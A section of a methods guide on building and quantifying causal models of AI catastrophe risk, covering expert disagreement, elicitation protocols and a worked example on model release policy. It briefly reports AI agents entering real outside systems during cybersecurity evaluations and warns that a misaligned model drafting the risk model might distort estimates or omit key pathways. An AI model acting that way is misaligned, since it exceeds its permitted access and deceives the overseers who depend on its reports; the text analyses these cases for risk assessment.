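The experts' separate accounts will rarely match. Before trying to reconcile them, the facilitator should find out why they differ. Some disputes disappear once the experts define their terms, while others reflect different beliefs about how harm occurs.

### Four kinds of disagreement

| Disagreement | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Different definitions | One expert counts a stolen customer password as theft of the model, while another counts only a copy of the weights | Ask both to classify the same short cases, then agree on a rule |
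| A missing event | One expert goes straight from theft to attack, while another says thieves must first find computers that can run the model | Add the event, or record why it makes no difference |
| A disputed arrow or stage | One expert says that test results affect theft, because rumours of a powerful model attract thieves | Ask for the mechanism, and keep the arrow or the separate stages if it is credible |
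| A disputed order | One expert puts the tests before the release plan, while another puts them after it | Ask whether a change in one event would have changed the other |

The facilitator should settle definitions before the other disputes.

Accounts can also differ because each expert has concentrated on a different part of the process. *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern, 2020) sets out when an analyst can merge two experts' causal models. Roughly, for each variable the models share, the analyst must be able to give one model precedence on what influences that variable. In the release example, the analyst might give precedence to a specialist in company decisions on the release choice, and to a specialist in attackers on safeguard failure. The analyst can then use the merged model to answer questions that neither expert's model could answer alone, such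 as what would happen if a regulator changed both the company's incentives and its safeguards.

Alrajeh and colleagues found that real models, such as those of crime prevention and radicalisation in prisons, often fail this test. They propose isolating the disputed part and merging the rest. This is enough when the dispute doesn't affect the decision. For instance, if two experts disagree about why companies publish weights, a regulator comparing two safeguards for hosted models can leave that question open.

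### Consensus and Delphi rounds

The simplest way to settle the remaining disputes is for the facilitator to take the group through them one by one in a meeting. Confident members can dominate a meeting, so the Delphi method has people answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and then revise their own, usually over two or three rounds.

*BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) describes an online system that applies this idea to Bayesian networks. Participants use pseudonyms and work through six steps, from exploring the problem to writing a report. At each step, they must submit their own attempt before seeing anyone else's. A facilitator assembles the group's version and has the final say. The system has no fixed rounds, because several rounds at each of six steps would take too long. But participants see one another's work directly, so an early or forceful contribution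 may still sway the group.

Only one of the BARD trials tested structure on its own. Crawford, Bolger and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the production and evaluation of structural models using a Delphi process*, asked people with a little training to draw structures for two problems. Each participant then saw six other structures, rated them and could revise their own. Measured against a model answer, the revised structures were better than the first attempts, and the top-rated ones were better still. Rating also seemed quicker and easier than revising, but it cannot add an event that nobody has drawn.

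Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, report gains of 0.5 to 1.3 standard deviations in a trial of this design. The researchers had selected the six structures beforehand from the work of earlier participants, so a real panel's drafts might be less helpful.

*Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* describes another trial, in which 29 people used BARD alone. They outscored 30 people with generic training in reasoning by 0.8 standard deviations.

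The largest trial began with 256 people. Korb and colleagues randomly assigned 58 of them to work alone and the rest to 25 BARD teams. The participants solved three problems over five weeks, and markers scored their written answers. The effect sizes below are the differences in score between the two groups, divided by the standard deviation of the individuals' scores.

| Problem | Mean score, individuals | Mean score, BARD teams | Effect size |
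|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and cancer | 3.5 | 7.4 | 1.6 |
| Software error, part 1 | 4.1 | 8.4 | 2.2 for both parts |
| Software error, part 2 | 2.8 | 9.8 | |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 1.4 for both parts |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 3.0 | 5.4 | |

The effects are very large, but the teams had several members, special software and different training, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. About half the participants in each group dropped out. The problems also had known answers and supplied the necessary probabilities, whereas a panel on AI risk must first decide what belongs in the problem.

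The result supports having experts draft a structure alone, compare it anonymously with others and then improve the best drafts. A facilitator could do this with either type of graph. The result doesn't show that Bayesian networks are better than chain event graphs, because the teams using Bayesian networks had software, while the researchers taught individuals to use chain event graphs on paper.

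### Voting on arrows

*Aggregating Causal Judgments* (Bradley, Dietrich and List, 2014) shows that a majority vote on each disputed arrow can approve a combination of arrows that no expert believes in and that cannot form a Bayesian network. In the paper's example, three experts advise an aid agency about famine.

| Arrow | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop yields to famine | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
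| Famine to political conflict | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Political conflict to crop yields | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |

None of the experts has drawn a cycle, but all three arrows win and together they form one.

Changing the voting rule cannot fully solve the problem. Bradley and colleagues prove that, with three or more variables, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts any combination of graphs without cycles.
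- It always produces a graph without cycles.
- It decides each arrow only by the votes on that arrow, and treats "yes" and "no" alike.
- It does not simply adopt one fixed expert's graph.

A panel can avoid cycles by including an arrow only if it gets more than (m − 1)/m of the votes, where m is the number of variables. The repaired release network has six variables, so a panel of ten would need nine votes for each arrow. That rule would leave out most disputed arrows, even one that eight of the ten experts supported.

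It is better for the experts to agree on the order of events first. If arrows can run only from earlier events to later ones, no cycle can form, however few votes an arrow needs to be included. The facilitator can then include any arrow for which at least one expert offers a credible mechanism, since an unnecessary arrow does less damage than a missing one.

Voting can also omit a connection that every expert believes exists. Suppose all the experts agree that theft leads to attacks, but one thinks thieves sell the model to criminals, another that they pass it to a government and a third that they publish it. No route wins a majority, so the vote leaves theft unconnected to attacks.

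The colours of a staged tree raise a similar difficulty. Suppose one expert thinks that a stolen model and a model whose safeguards have failed are equally dangerous, but that a published model differs. A second expert thinks that only the published model and the one with failed safeguards are equally dangerous, and a third thinks that all three are. Most of the experts then equate the stolen model with the one whose safeguards have failed, and most equate that one with the published model, but most also think that the stolen and published models differ. These three majority views cannot all be true. The facilitator can avoid this by giving situations the same colour only if every expert would do so. In this case, the three situations would need three probabilities instead of one.

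Nor can a panel avoid the problem by averaging everyone's probabilities without agreeing on a structure. Suppose two experts both think that drought and political instability are independent. One gives each event a probability of 0.2 and the other gives each 0.6. The averages are 0.4 and 0.4, so the probability of both should be 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. But averaging the experts' own probabilities for both events gives

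(0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6) / 2 = 0.20

The average therefore implies that drought makes instability more likely, although neither expert thinks so. Some statisticians conclude that a group's probabilities need not preserve independence. Bradley and colleagues think they should preserve it when the experts share a causal reason for the independence. They recommend agreeing on the graph before combining the probabilities.

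### Keeping rival graphs

If a dispute remains after all this, the team can keep more than one graph. Participants in the AI risk modeling workshop were moving towards agreement that the field needs several models. Jackson and colleagues argue that similar results from models with different assumptions are a reason for more confidence, and that different results show which assumptions matter most. The models may also give different estimates of the expected damage but still rank the available precautions in the same order, which may be all a regulator needs to choose between protection against theft and safeguards for customers.

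But the models' agreement means little unless they are independent. Two teams that read the same papers and question the same experts may leave out the same pathway.

A formal way to combine rival graphs is Bayesian model averaging, which gives each graph a weight and averages their answers:

P(attack | data) = sum over all graphs of P(attack | graph, data) × P(graph | data)

A graph's weight, P(graph | data), is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability it assigns to the data. If two graphs start with equal weights and one assigns each of ten observed cases twice the probability that the other does, the data favour that graph by 1,024 (2¹⁰) to one. With no cases, the weights would stay equal.

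In *Bayesian Model Averaging of Chain Event Graphs for Robust Explanatory Modelling*, Strong and Smith (2022) sample the possible staged trees, because even five two-valued events allow about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ of them. They discard any chain event graph that is less than a twentieth as probable as the best one, or that has a more probable simpler version.

They tested the method on 10,000 of the simulated records for the falls programme. Twenty-five graphs remained, and the most probable one was not the graph that had generated the records. The 25 graphs differed in which people had the same chance of falling. But in all of them, among people whom health workers had assessed as high-risk, living in an institution made no difference to referral or treatment. With five times as many records, only two graphs remained.

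Nobody has thousands of records of AI catastrophes, so the weights in an AI risk model would mostly reflect what the team believed at the start. Alrajeh and colleagues propose basing the weights on how far the decision-maker trusts each expert. This is workable, but a single average would hide both the disagreement and the subjective judgement about whom to believe. The regulator would learn more from seeing each graph's answer separately, along with the disputed claim on which the graphs differ.

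### Structures drafted by language models

A language model can draft a graph in minutes, which is appealing when experts are scarce. *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes PromptBN, a method that gives a model descriptions of the variables and requests the whole network in one query. The model must provide the graph both as a list of each variable's parents and as a list of arrows. Software checks the output and prompts the model again if it fails. These checks can catch a malformed graph, but they cannot show that an arrow is right. The method also needs a list of variables, and finding them is often the harder task.

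A system working from documents would have to find the events and causal claims in the text, recognise when different descriptions refer to the same event, and then propose arrows. The software for engineers' failure reports already does part of this. A facilitator using such a system should ask for the passage each arrow is based on, so that an expert can check whether the passage supports the claim.

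*ANCHOR* (2026) presents a system in which a language model generates relevant factors and arranges them in a hierarchy, and a Bayesian model then calculates the probabilities. The paper reports better-calibrated probabilities and fewer "unknown" answers. But it warns that invented structures can carry over into the Bayesian model, and that some of the "unknown" answers may have been replaced by confident mistakes.

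The validation studies that Jackson and colleagues review concern numerical estimates. In one, language models supplied starting probabilities for tasks such as clinical classification. Another found that the models' estimates favoured well-documented settings and varied from model to model. Neither study shows that a language model can identify the events and dependences that lead to an AI catastrophe. Newer models may do better, but a panel would still have no correct graph against which to check the models' drafts.

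Using an AI system to draft the risk model also risks circularity, because the system may resemble those whose risks it describes. Jackson and colleagues warn that AI models that are more aware of being evaluated may give biased or strategically distorted estimates. The structure they propose could be biased or distorted too. A misaligned model might omit the pathway its developers most need to see, and even a well-behaved one might omit it because few people have written about it.

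A language model is therefore more useful for additional criticism than for writing the first draft. Once the experts have given their accounts, the facilitator can ask language models from several developers which events are missing and then put any plausible suggestions to the panel.

### Testing the structure before the numbers

The team can test a structure before anyone gives a probability, for example by tracing real incidents, including near misses, through the graph from start to finish. In a chain event graph, each incident should follow exactly one path. In a Bayesian network, the team should be able to give every variable a value without stretching its definition. If the team cannot trace an incident at all, the model lacks an event or an outcome.

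Experts who did not help build the graph should also examine it, after first describing the routes to harm without seeing it. The facilitator can then ask them for a plausible story that the graph cannot represent. To test how carefully they check, the facilitator can remove an important arrow or branch from their copy and see whether they object, much as SaferAI tested a reviewer with false probabilities.

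These reviewers need to be independent. The workshop participants argued that an organisation should not audit a risk model after providing services to its developers. They also suggested that structures may be more useful to share than numbers, which tend to be more sensitive. A team could therefore show outsiders its graph even if it had to keep its estimates confidential.

Nicholson and colleagues point out that most Bayesian network software lacks support for structured validation by experts. They cite Pitchforth and Mengersen's 2013 framework, which adapts seven tests from psychological measurement. Most of the tests can begin with the network's structure alone.

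| Test | Question about the structure | The release example |
|---|---|---|
| Nomological validity | Does the model fit into the wider research on the subject? | It fits research on misuse, but ignores research on AI systems that act without permission |
| Face validity | Does it look right to experts? | It does to the panel, but they built it |
| Content validity | Does it include everything relevant, and nothing else? | It has no pathway for harm before release |
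| Concurrent validity | Does part of it work like the same part of another model? | The team could compare its theft step with a model of theft at other companies |
| Convergent validity | Does it resemble models of similar problems? | Like SaferAI's models, it separates an AI system's capability from the success of an attack |
| Discriminant validity | Does it differ from models of different problems? | A model of accidents should not have the same structure, since no attacker needs access |
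| Predictive validity | Does it behave like the real process? | Most of this test has to wait for probabilities and records |

These tests are more useful for finding faults than for confirming a structure, and the release example already fails the content test. A structure that passes could still be wrong, because agreement with other models may only mean that they share a mistake, and face validity depends on the same intuitions that produced the graph.

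If the process later produces a steady supply of cases, the team can also test the structure statistically. Wilkerson and Smith (2019), in *Bayesian Diagnostics for Chain Event Graphs*, predict each new case from the previous ones and measure how surprising the result is. In the study of children in Christchurch, their method showed that a Bayesian network predicted stressful family events badly, especially for households with low social and economic status. A developer might have enough records to check the safeguard step this way, but not the step from access to catastrophe.

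### Incidents with no path through the graph

Several incidents in 2026 provide a test for the release example. During cybersecurity evaluations, AI agents entered real computer systems that were not part of the evaluations. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of one case in August, and Anthropic assessed four cases involving its own models in September. The instructions given to Anthropic's models described the setting as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet.

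Such a case does not fit the release graph. The graph starts with the capability test and moves to the release choice, but the agent enters the outside system while the test is still under way. Theft and safeguard failure do not fit either, because both involve outsiders trying to use the model, and in this case nobody outside the company had to act.

The definition of harm also leaves out disasters during testing. The regulator asked about the year after the developer finishes the model, but the rule counts only attacks within a year of the release choice. The facilitator should start the one-year period when the developer finishes the model and state that an attack counts even if an AI agent carries it out without anyone intending it.

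In the chain event graph, the facilitator adds two events after capability:

1. Does the model enter an outside system during testing?
2. If it does, does this cause serious harm?

If serious harm occurs, the path goes straight to the endpoint, because the outcome the regulator wants to prevent has already happened. Otherwise, the path rejoins the old graph at the release choice. Each event needs one position for capable models and one for the others, so the graph grows from ten positions to 14. If the experts give different probabilities for the two kinds of model, the number of probabilities also rises from ten to 14. The underlying tree grows much more, from 17 situations to 37, because everything after the release choice now appears twice for each level of capability.

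To repair the Bayesian network, the analyst adds one variable for entering an outside system and another for early harm. Arrows run from capability to both new variables, from entering an outside system to early harm, and from early harm to final harm. The network then has eight variables and 12 arrows. The analyst sets the probability of early harm to zero if the model has not entered an outside system, and the probability of final harm to one if early harm has occurred. With a tree-structured table for final harm, the network also needs 14 probabilities.

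The network still includes a release choice after early harm, with the usual probabilities. This doesn't change the probability of harm, but it could distort the probability that the company publishes the model, since a company whose model has caused a disaster would probably change its plans. The analyst can fix this by adding an arrow from early harm to the release choice and a fourth outcome, "release halted". The chain event graph avoids the problem because the path ends at early harm.

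The panel also has to decide whether an incident that causes no serious harm affects the release choice. If such an incident makes companies more cautious, the facilitator splits each of the two release positions in the chain event graph, or adds an arrow from the incident to the release choice in the Bayesian network. Either change adds four probabilities.

The incidents also cast doubt on the first expert's claim that an internal model adds no risk unless somebody steals it. The company may use the model for its own work after testing ends, and an agent that can enter outside systems during a test might also do so during that work. If the panel agrees, internal models that nobody has stolen need their own level of risk, separate from that of hosted models whose safeguards have held. That means splitting a position in the chain event graph or adding a third value to the access variable in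 the network.

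## Adding probabilities and seeing what the structure changes

Once the panel has agreed on a graph, the facilitator can list every question that needs a numerical answer. A Bayesian network needs one set of probabilities for each row of each table, while a chain event graph needs one for each stage, however many situations share it. The questions below come from the eight stages of the release example. To keep the arithmetic short, they use the graph with ten positions, without the later additions about incidents during testing. All the answers are invented.

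| Stage | Question for the experts | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Of 100 new models like this one, how many would give attackers real help? | 40 |
| Release choice, capable model | Of 100 capable models, how many would developers keep internal, host and publish? | 30, 60 and 10 |
| Release choice, model not capable | Of 100 models that are not capable, how many would developers keep internal, host and publish? | 10, 50 and 40 |
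| Theft | Of 100 internal models, how many would outsiders steal? | 10 |
| Safeguard failure | Of 100 hosted models, how many would have safeguards that fail? | 20 |
| Harm, capable model with unrestricted access | In how many of 1,000 such cases would a serious attack follow within the year? | 50 |
| Harm, capable model without unrestricted access | The same question | 5 |
| Harm, model not capable | The same question | 1 |

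The repaired Bayesian network, with a tree-structured table for harm, needs the same answers.

These answers cannot contradict each other, because each concerns a different branching point. Contradictions can arise if the facilitator also asks for totals. For example, if an expert puts the overall chance of a serious attack at 1% and the chance of a capable model at 40%, the chance of an attack given a capable model cannot be above 2.5%. *Sequential Refined Partitioning for probabilistic dependence assessment* (2018) recommends showing experts the range that their earlier answers leave open, and never asking them to keep more than one condition in mind. Positions help experts think about a single condition, because "Attackers have unrestricted use of a capable model" is easier to imagine than a table row with four separate conditions.

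### Asking for the probabilities

The IDEA protocol is a structured way to put such questions to a group. Its name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, set out the steps:

1. Each expert studies the questions and answers them privately. For the probability of an event, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess.
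2. The analyst shows the group everyone's answers under code names. The facilitator picks out answers that differ and asks what could make the true value so high or so low.
3. Each expert answers again, still privately.
4. The analyst averages the final answers, taking the lowest values, the highest values and the best guesses separately.

The extremes come first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it. The discussion is meant to expose misunderstandings and share evidence, so the experts don't have to agree at the end.

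For quantities, such as the number of attackers in SaferAI's models, the expert needs to give a fourth answer, which is how confident they are that the true value lies within the range. The analyst then stretches or shrinks every range to the same level of confidence. Suppose an expert's best guess is 10 attackers, with a range of 4 to 20 and 60% confidence. To get an 80% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, which gives roughly 2 to 23.

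Hemming and colleagues advise asking no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. The ten questions in the release example would fit into one day, while the 35 in the first version of the network would have taken two.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the method on future events at the Great Barrier Reef. They collected estimates from 76 people in eight groups and later compared them with monitoring data. When one group estimated the density of a coral-eating starfish, a single huge estimate pushed the average to 10.16, although everyone else had said 0.5 or less. After the discussion the average was 0.32, and the true figure was 0.14.

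Of the 44 people who changed a best guess in the second round, 36 became more accurate overall. The groups' ranges should have contained the truth 80% of the time. In the typical group, they did so 69% of the time before the discussion and 77% after it. But nobody in the study answered twice without a discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions a second time.

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used IDEA for one step of a cyberattack, the creation and deployment of malware. In a two-hour online workshop, they showed experts five hacking exercises of increasing difficulty. For each exercise, the experts estimated the attackers' chance of success with an AI model that could solve that exercise but nothing harder. They had seven and a half minutes for a first answer,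 five for discussion and two and a half for a second answer.

The experts put the chance of success at 30–35% with the models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. Those models are long out of date, but the problems with the exercise could easily recur. The experts disagreed widely, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misread the question. The researchers had also told all the experts beforehand that the chance without AI was 25%. The experts needed some baseline to estimate a change, but this one may have anchored their answers. To avoid anchoring, Hemming and colleagues recommend holding back background figures until after the first round.

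Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst already knows. If one expert says 2% and another says 10%, equal weights give 6%, but weights of three to one in favour of the first expert give 4%. The reef study cites a review of 73 earlier studies in which such weights improved group judgements. However, good seed questions are hard to find when a field has few known quantities. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for preferring IDEA in research on rare diseases. A panel of AI experts could practise by predicting next month's benchmark scores, but skill at that may not carry over to predicting rare attacks.

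In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a facilitator guides the experts towards a single distribution they can all accept for each quantity. This normally requires a face-to-face meeting, so IDEA is probably better for a panel spread over several countries. IDEA also keeps the experts' final answers separate, which shows the regulator how far they disagree.

### Shortening large tables

These methods improve each answer but don't reduce the number of questions. If a variable has many parents, the team may need to make an assumption about how their effects combine.

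The best-known assumption is the noisy-OR. It applies when any one of several causes can produce an effect, and each cause may fail to do so. If pᵢ is the probability that something blocks cause i, then

P(effect | causes present) = 1 − the product of pᵢ over the causes present

Suppose attackers can try to get past a hosted model's safeguards with clever prompts, stolen accounts or an insider's help. The developer blocks these with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. If attackers try all three, the safeguards fail with probability

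1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.316

An ordinary table for three causes has eight rows, but the noisy-OR needs only three numbers. With ten causes, it needs ten instead of 1,024. SaferAI uses the same calculation when only one of several routes has to succeed.

The assumption is that each cause works through its own mechanism, independently of the others. It fails if, for example, a stolen account with special permissions makes clever prompts more effective. *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures* proposes grouping causes that interact and assuming independence only between the groups. Here the experts could judge prompts and accounts together, so the team would need four numbers instead of three. If the experts thought the combination would succeed half the time, the probability of failure with all three methods would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.525.

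*Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (Drury, Barons and Smith, 2025) compared several such shortcuts on one table from a network for heart disease. The table gives the probability of anxiety for 24 combinations of sex, depression, high blood pressure and hours of sleep. Its entries came from a large set of health records, so the researchers could measure how far each shortcut's probabilities were from those in the table.

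| Shortcut | Probabilities needed | Average error per row, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the parent that matters least | 12 | 2.7 |
| Combine two parents into one variable | 8 | 2.1 |
| Combine all four parents by one fixed rule | 2 | 5.3 |
| Give each parent an independent mechanism | 9 | 2.3 |
| Group the parents that interact | 14 | 1.5 |

Combining two parents did slightly better than giving each parent its own mechanism, and needed one fewer number. These errors are the smallest each shortcut could achieve, because a computer fitted the settings to the correct answers. Experts would not have those answers, so they would do worse. Even an error of two percentage points would be far too large for a rare event such as serious harm in the release example.

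The access variable in the repaired release network also combines several parents into one. The panel believes the rule for combining them is correct, so in its view the combination introduces no error. A team should look for a meaningful combination like this before using a formula.

### Recording how sure the experts are

Two experts may both say that thieves take one internal model in ten, one after studying dozens of break-ins and the other after reading two news reports. A Dirichlet distribution can record the difference. For a stage with k outcomes, it has k positive numbers, α₁ to αₖ, which work like counts of imaginary past cases. The expected probability of outcome j is

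αⱼ / (α₁ + … + αₖ)

and the sum of the numbers shows how firmly the expert holds the view. When real cases arrive, the analyst adds them to the imaginary ones.

For example, the expected shares of capable models that developers keep internal, host and publish are 30%, 60% and 10% under both Dirichlet(3, 6, 1) and Dirichlet(30, 60, 10). If the regulator then sees developers keep two of ten capable models internal, host four and publish four, the first distribution becomes Dirichlet(5, 10, 5), and the expected share of published models rises to 25%. The second becomes Dirichlet(32, 64, 14), and the share rises only to about 13%.

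Calley and Williamson, who wrote the stCEG package, warn of a trap in asking experts for imaginary cases. An expert may think that the cases have to add up across the whole graph, as if one crowd of models were moving through it. If 1,000 models enter the release tree, the answers above send 180 of them to the theft stage. An expert who accepted that figure would be claiming as much knowledge as 180 real cases would give, despite perhaps knowing of only a handful. The package's authors describe two questions, proposed by Shenvi, that avoid the trap:

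1. How many cases would you be comfortable sending to this point? Give a small number if you are unsure.
2. How would you divide them among the possible outcomes?

An expert who imagines 20 internal models and says thieves would steal two of them has given a Dirichlet(2, 18) distribution for theft. The same expert might imagine 50 models for safeguard failure. These totals, 20 and 50, don't need to match anything elsewhere in the graph.

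A facilitator should also ask these questions once per stage, not once per situation, because the package's method adds up the distributions of all the situations in a stage. An expert asked separately about theft of capable models and of harmless ones might answer "20 models" twice based on the same evidence, and the method would then count that evidence twice. For harm from models that are not capable, which covers five situations, it would count the evidence five times.

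stCEG's default settings are another danger. They can give every outcome of a situation a count of one, which is meant to express ignorance, but for harm this implies a 50% chance of a serious attack. Even after 100 cases without an attack, the expected probability would be 1/102, or about 1%, ten times the panel's figure for a model that is not capable.

Jiang and colleagues advise showing experts how many real cases their answers count as, so that they can lower the number if it would outweigh the data from a clinical trial. In AI risk there may be almost no data, in which case the panel's estimates of harm will reach the regulator nearly unchanged.

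### The numbers in the release example

With the panel's answers, the chance that attackers gain unrestricted use of a capable model is

0.3 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.25

The three terms are for theft, safeguard failure and publication. Since 40% of models are capable, attackers have unrestricted use of a capable model in 0.4 × 0.25 = 10% of all cases.

| What attackers have | Probability | Chance of a serious attack | Contribution to the risk |
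|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted use of a capable model | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50% |
| No unrestricted use of the capable model | 0.30 | 0.005 | 0.15% |
| A model that is not capable | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.06% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.71% |

The total is 0.71% whichever graph carries the numbers, since the chain event graph and the repaired network are equivalent.

Now suppose the regulator requires developers to host the capable models that they would otherwise publish. The release probabilities for capable models change from 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.3, 0.7 and 0. The chance of unrestricted access falls from 0.25 to 0.17, and the total risk becomes

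0.4 × (0.17 × 0.05 + 0.83 × 0.005) + 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.00566

or about 0.57%, a fall of 20%. The same method answers the regulator's original question about theft and safeguards. Halving the chance of theft would cut the total risk by about 4%, and halving the chance of safeguard failure would cut it by about 15%.

### What one wrong merger does

The panel gave theft, safeguard failure and publication the same 5% risk of a serious attack. Suppose this is wrong: because developers can cut off customers who misuse a hosted model, the risk after safeguard failure is really 3%, while the other two routes stay at 5%. The facilitator splits the stage, and the total risk becomes

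0.4 × (0.03 × 0.05 + 0.12 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.005) + 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.00614

or 0.61%. With the hosting rule it is 0.45%, a fall of 26%. The wrong merger therefore made the risk look too high and the rule look less effective than it is. In the merged graph, moving a model from publication to hosting helps only if the safeguards hold. With the stage split, it also helps when they fail.

An expert who answered the merged question might not have said 5%. The correct average over the three routes is 4.04%, because nearly half of the cases of unrestricted access come from safeguard failure. With that figure, the merged graph gives the right total of 0.61%. But it still gives the wrong estimate of the hosting rule's effect. Under the rule, safeguard failure accounts for 82% of the cases, so 4.04% is no longer the right average.

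The table compares these versions and one with another structural mistake, a missing arrow from capability to release choice. In that version, developers publish the correct overall share of models (28%), but they publish capable and harmless models at the same rate.

| Version | Risk now | Risk with the hosting rule | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three routes merged, at 5% | 0.71% | 0.57% | 20% |
| Safeguard failure split off, at 3% | 0.61% | 0.45% | 26% |
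| Three routes merged, at the correct average of 4.04% | 0.61% | 0.50% | 18% |
| Three routes at 5%, no link between capability and release | 0.99% | 0.59% | 41% |

The missing arrow causes larger errors than the merger. It raises the estimated risk by 40% and doubles the apparent benefit of the rule, even though every overall probability for capability and release is correct.

### Wrong numbers and wrong structures

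Numbers can be wrong too, and the usual check is to change them one at a time. Here is the effect of doubling each of six answers in the original version.

| Probability doubled | Risk now | Fall with the hosting rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71% | 20% |
| The model is capable | 1.32% | 22% |
| Theft | 0.76% | 19% |
| Safeguard failure | 0.93% | 12% |
| Attack, capable model with unrestricted access | 1.21% | 25% |
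| Attack, capable model without unrestricted access | 0.86% | 15% |
| Attack, model not capable | 0.77% | 19% |

Several of these errors change the total risk more than the wrong merger did, so the estimates need care even when the structure is sound. In the table, doubling the probability of theft hardly changes the total, but doubling the risk from unrestricted access changes it a great deal, so the experts' time is better spent on the second estimate. Drury and colleagues cite British government guidance that recommends starting with informal estimates, then using formal elicitation for the quantities that turn out to matter.

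This check cannot find the wrong merger, because no single value for the merged risk gives both the correct total risk and the correct fall. A value of 4.04% gives the right total but a fall of 18%. Getting the fall up to 26% takes a value of about 12%, which puts the total risk at 1.4%. The team therefore has to vary the structure as well, by splitting the stages and adding the arrows that the experts argued about, and see whether the regulator's choice changes. In this case it probably would not, since the hosting rule reduces the risk in all four versions. It might if the rule were expensive and worth having only for a reduction of a quarter or more.

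### When a new branch probability gives the effect of a policy

The calculation for the hosting rule replaced only the probabilities at one branching point. Comparing the models that developers already host with those they already publish would have been a mistake, as the next table shows.

| Release choice | Risk among models that developers now release this way | Risk if every developer had to release this way |
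|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 0.68% | 0.62% |
| Published | 0.80% | 2.06% |

At present, publishing looks only slightly more dangerous than hosting because developers seldom publish capable models. Only one published model in seven is capable. If every developer had to publish, four models in ten would be capable, and the risk would be more than three times as high as with hosting.

The direction of the arrows matters when calculating the effect of a policy. Reversing the arrow between capability and release choice leaves the network's probabilities unchanged, but the reversed network would give the figures in the first column as the policy's effect, as if making a developer publish a model could make it less capable. Drury and colleagues note that modellers often draw arrows to show causes, especially when they want to study interventions. The same applies to the order of events in a tree.

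An analyst can calculate a policy's effect by replacing branch probabilities if three conditions hold:

- The graph puts causes before their effects, at least around the branching point that the policy changes.
- The policy doesn't change any other probability in the graph. A ban on publishing capable models, for instance, must not lead developers to build fewer of them or to rig the tests.
- The cases that the policy moves to a new branch behave like those already there.

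The third condition is easy to overlook. A developer that wanted to publish its model may have put little work into safeguards for hosting it. Suppose the safeguards fail half the time for developers that host only because of the rule, and one time in five for the others. In the original version of the example, the rule would then reduce the risk from 0.71% to 0.62%, a fall of 13% instead of 20%. To represent this, the facilitator would give developers that host only because of the rule their own branch and ask the experts separately about those developers' safeguards.
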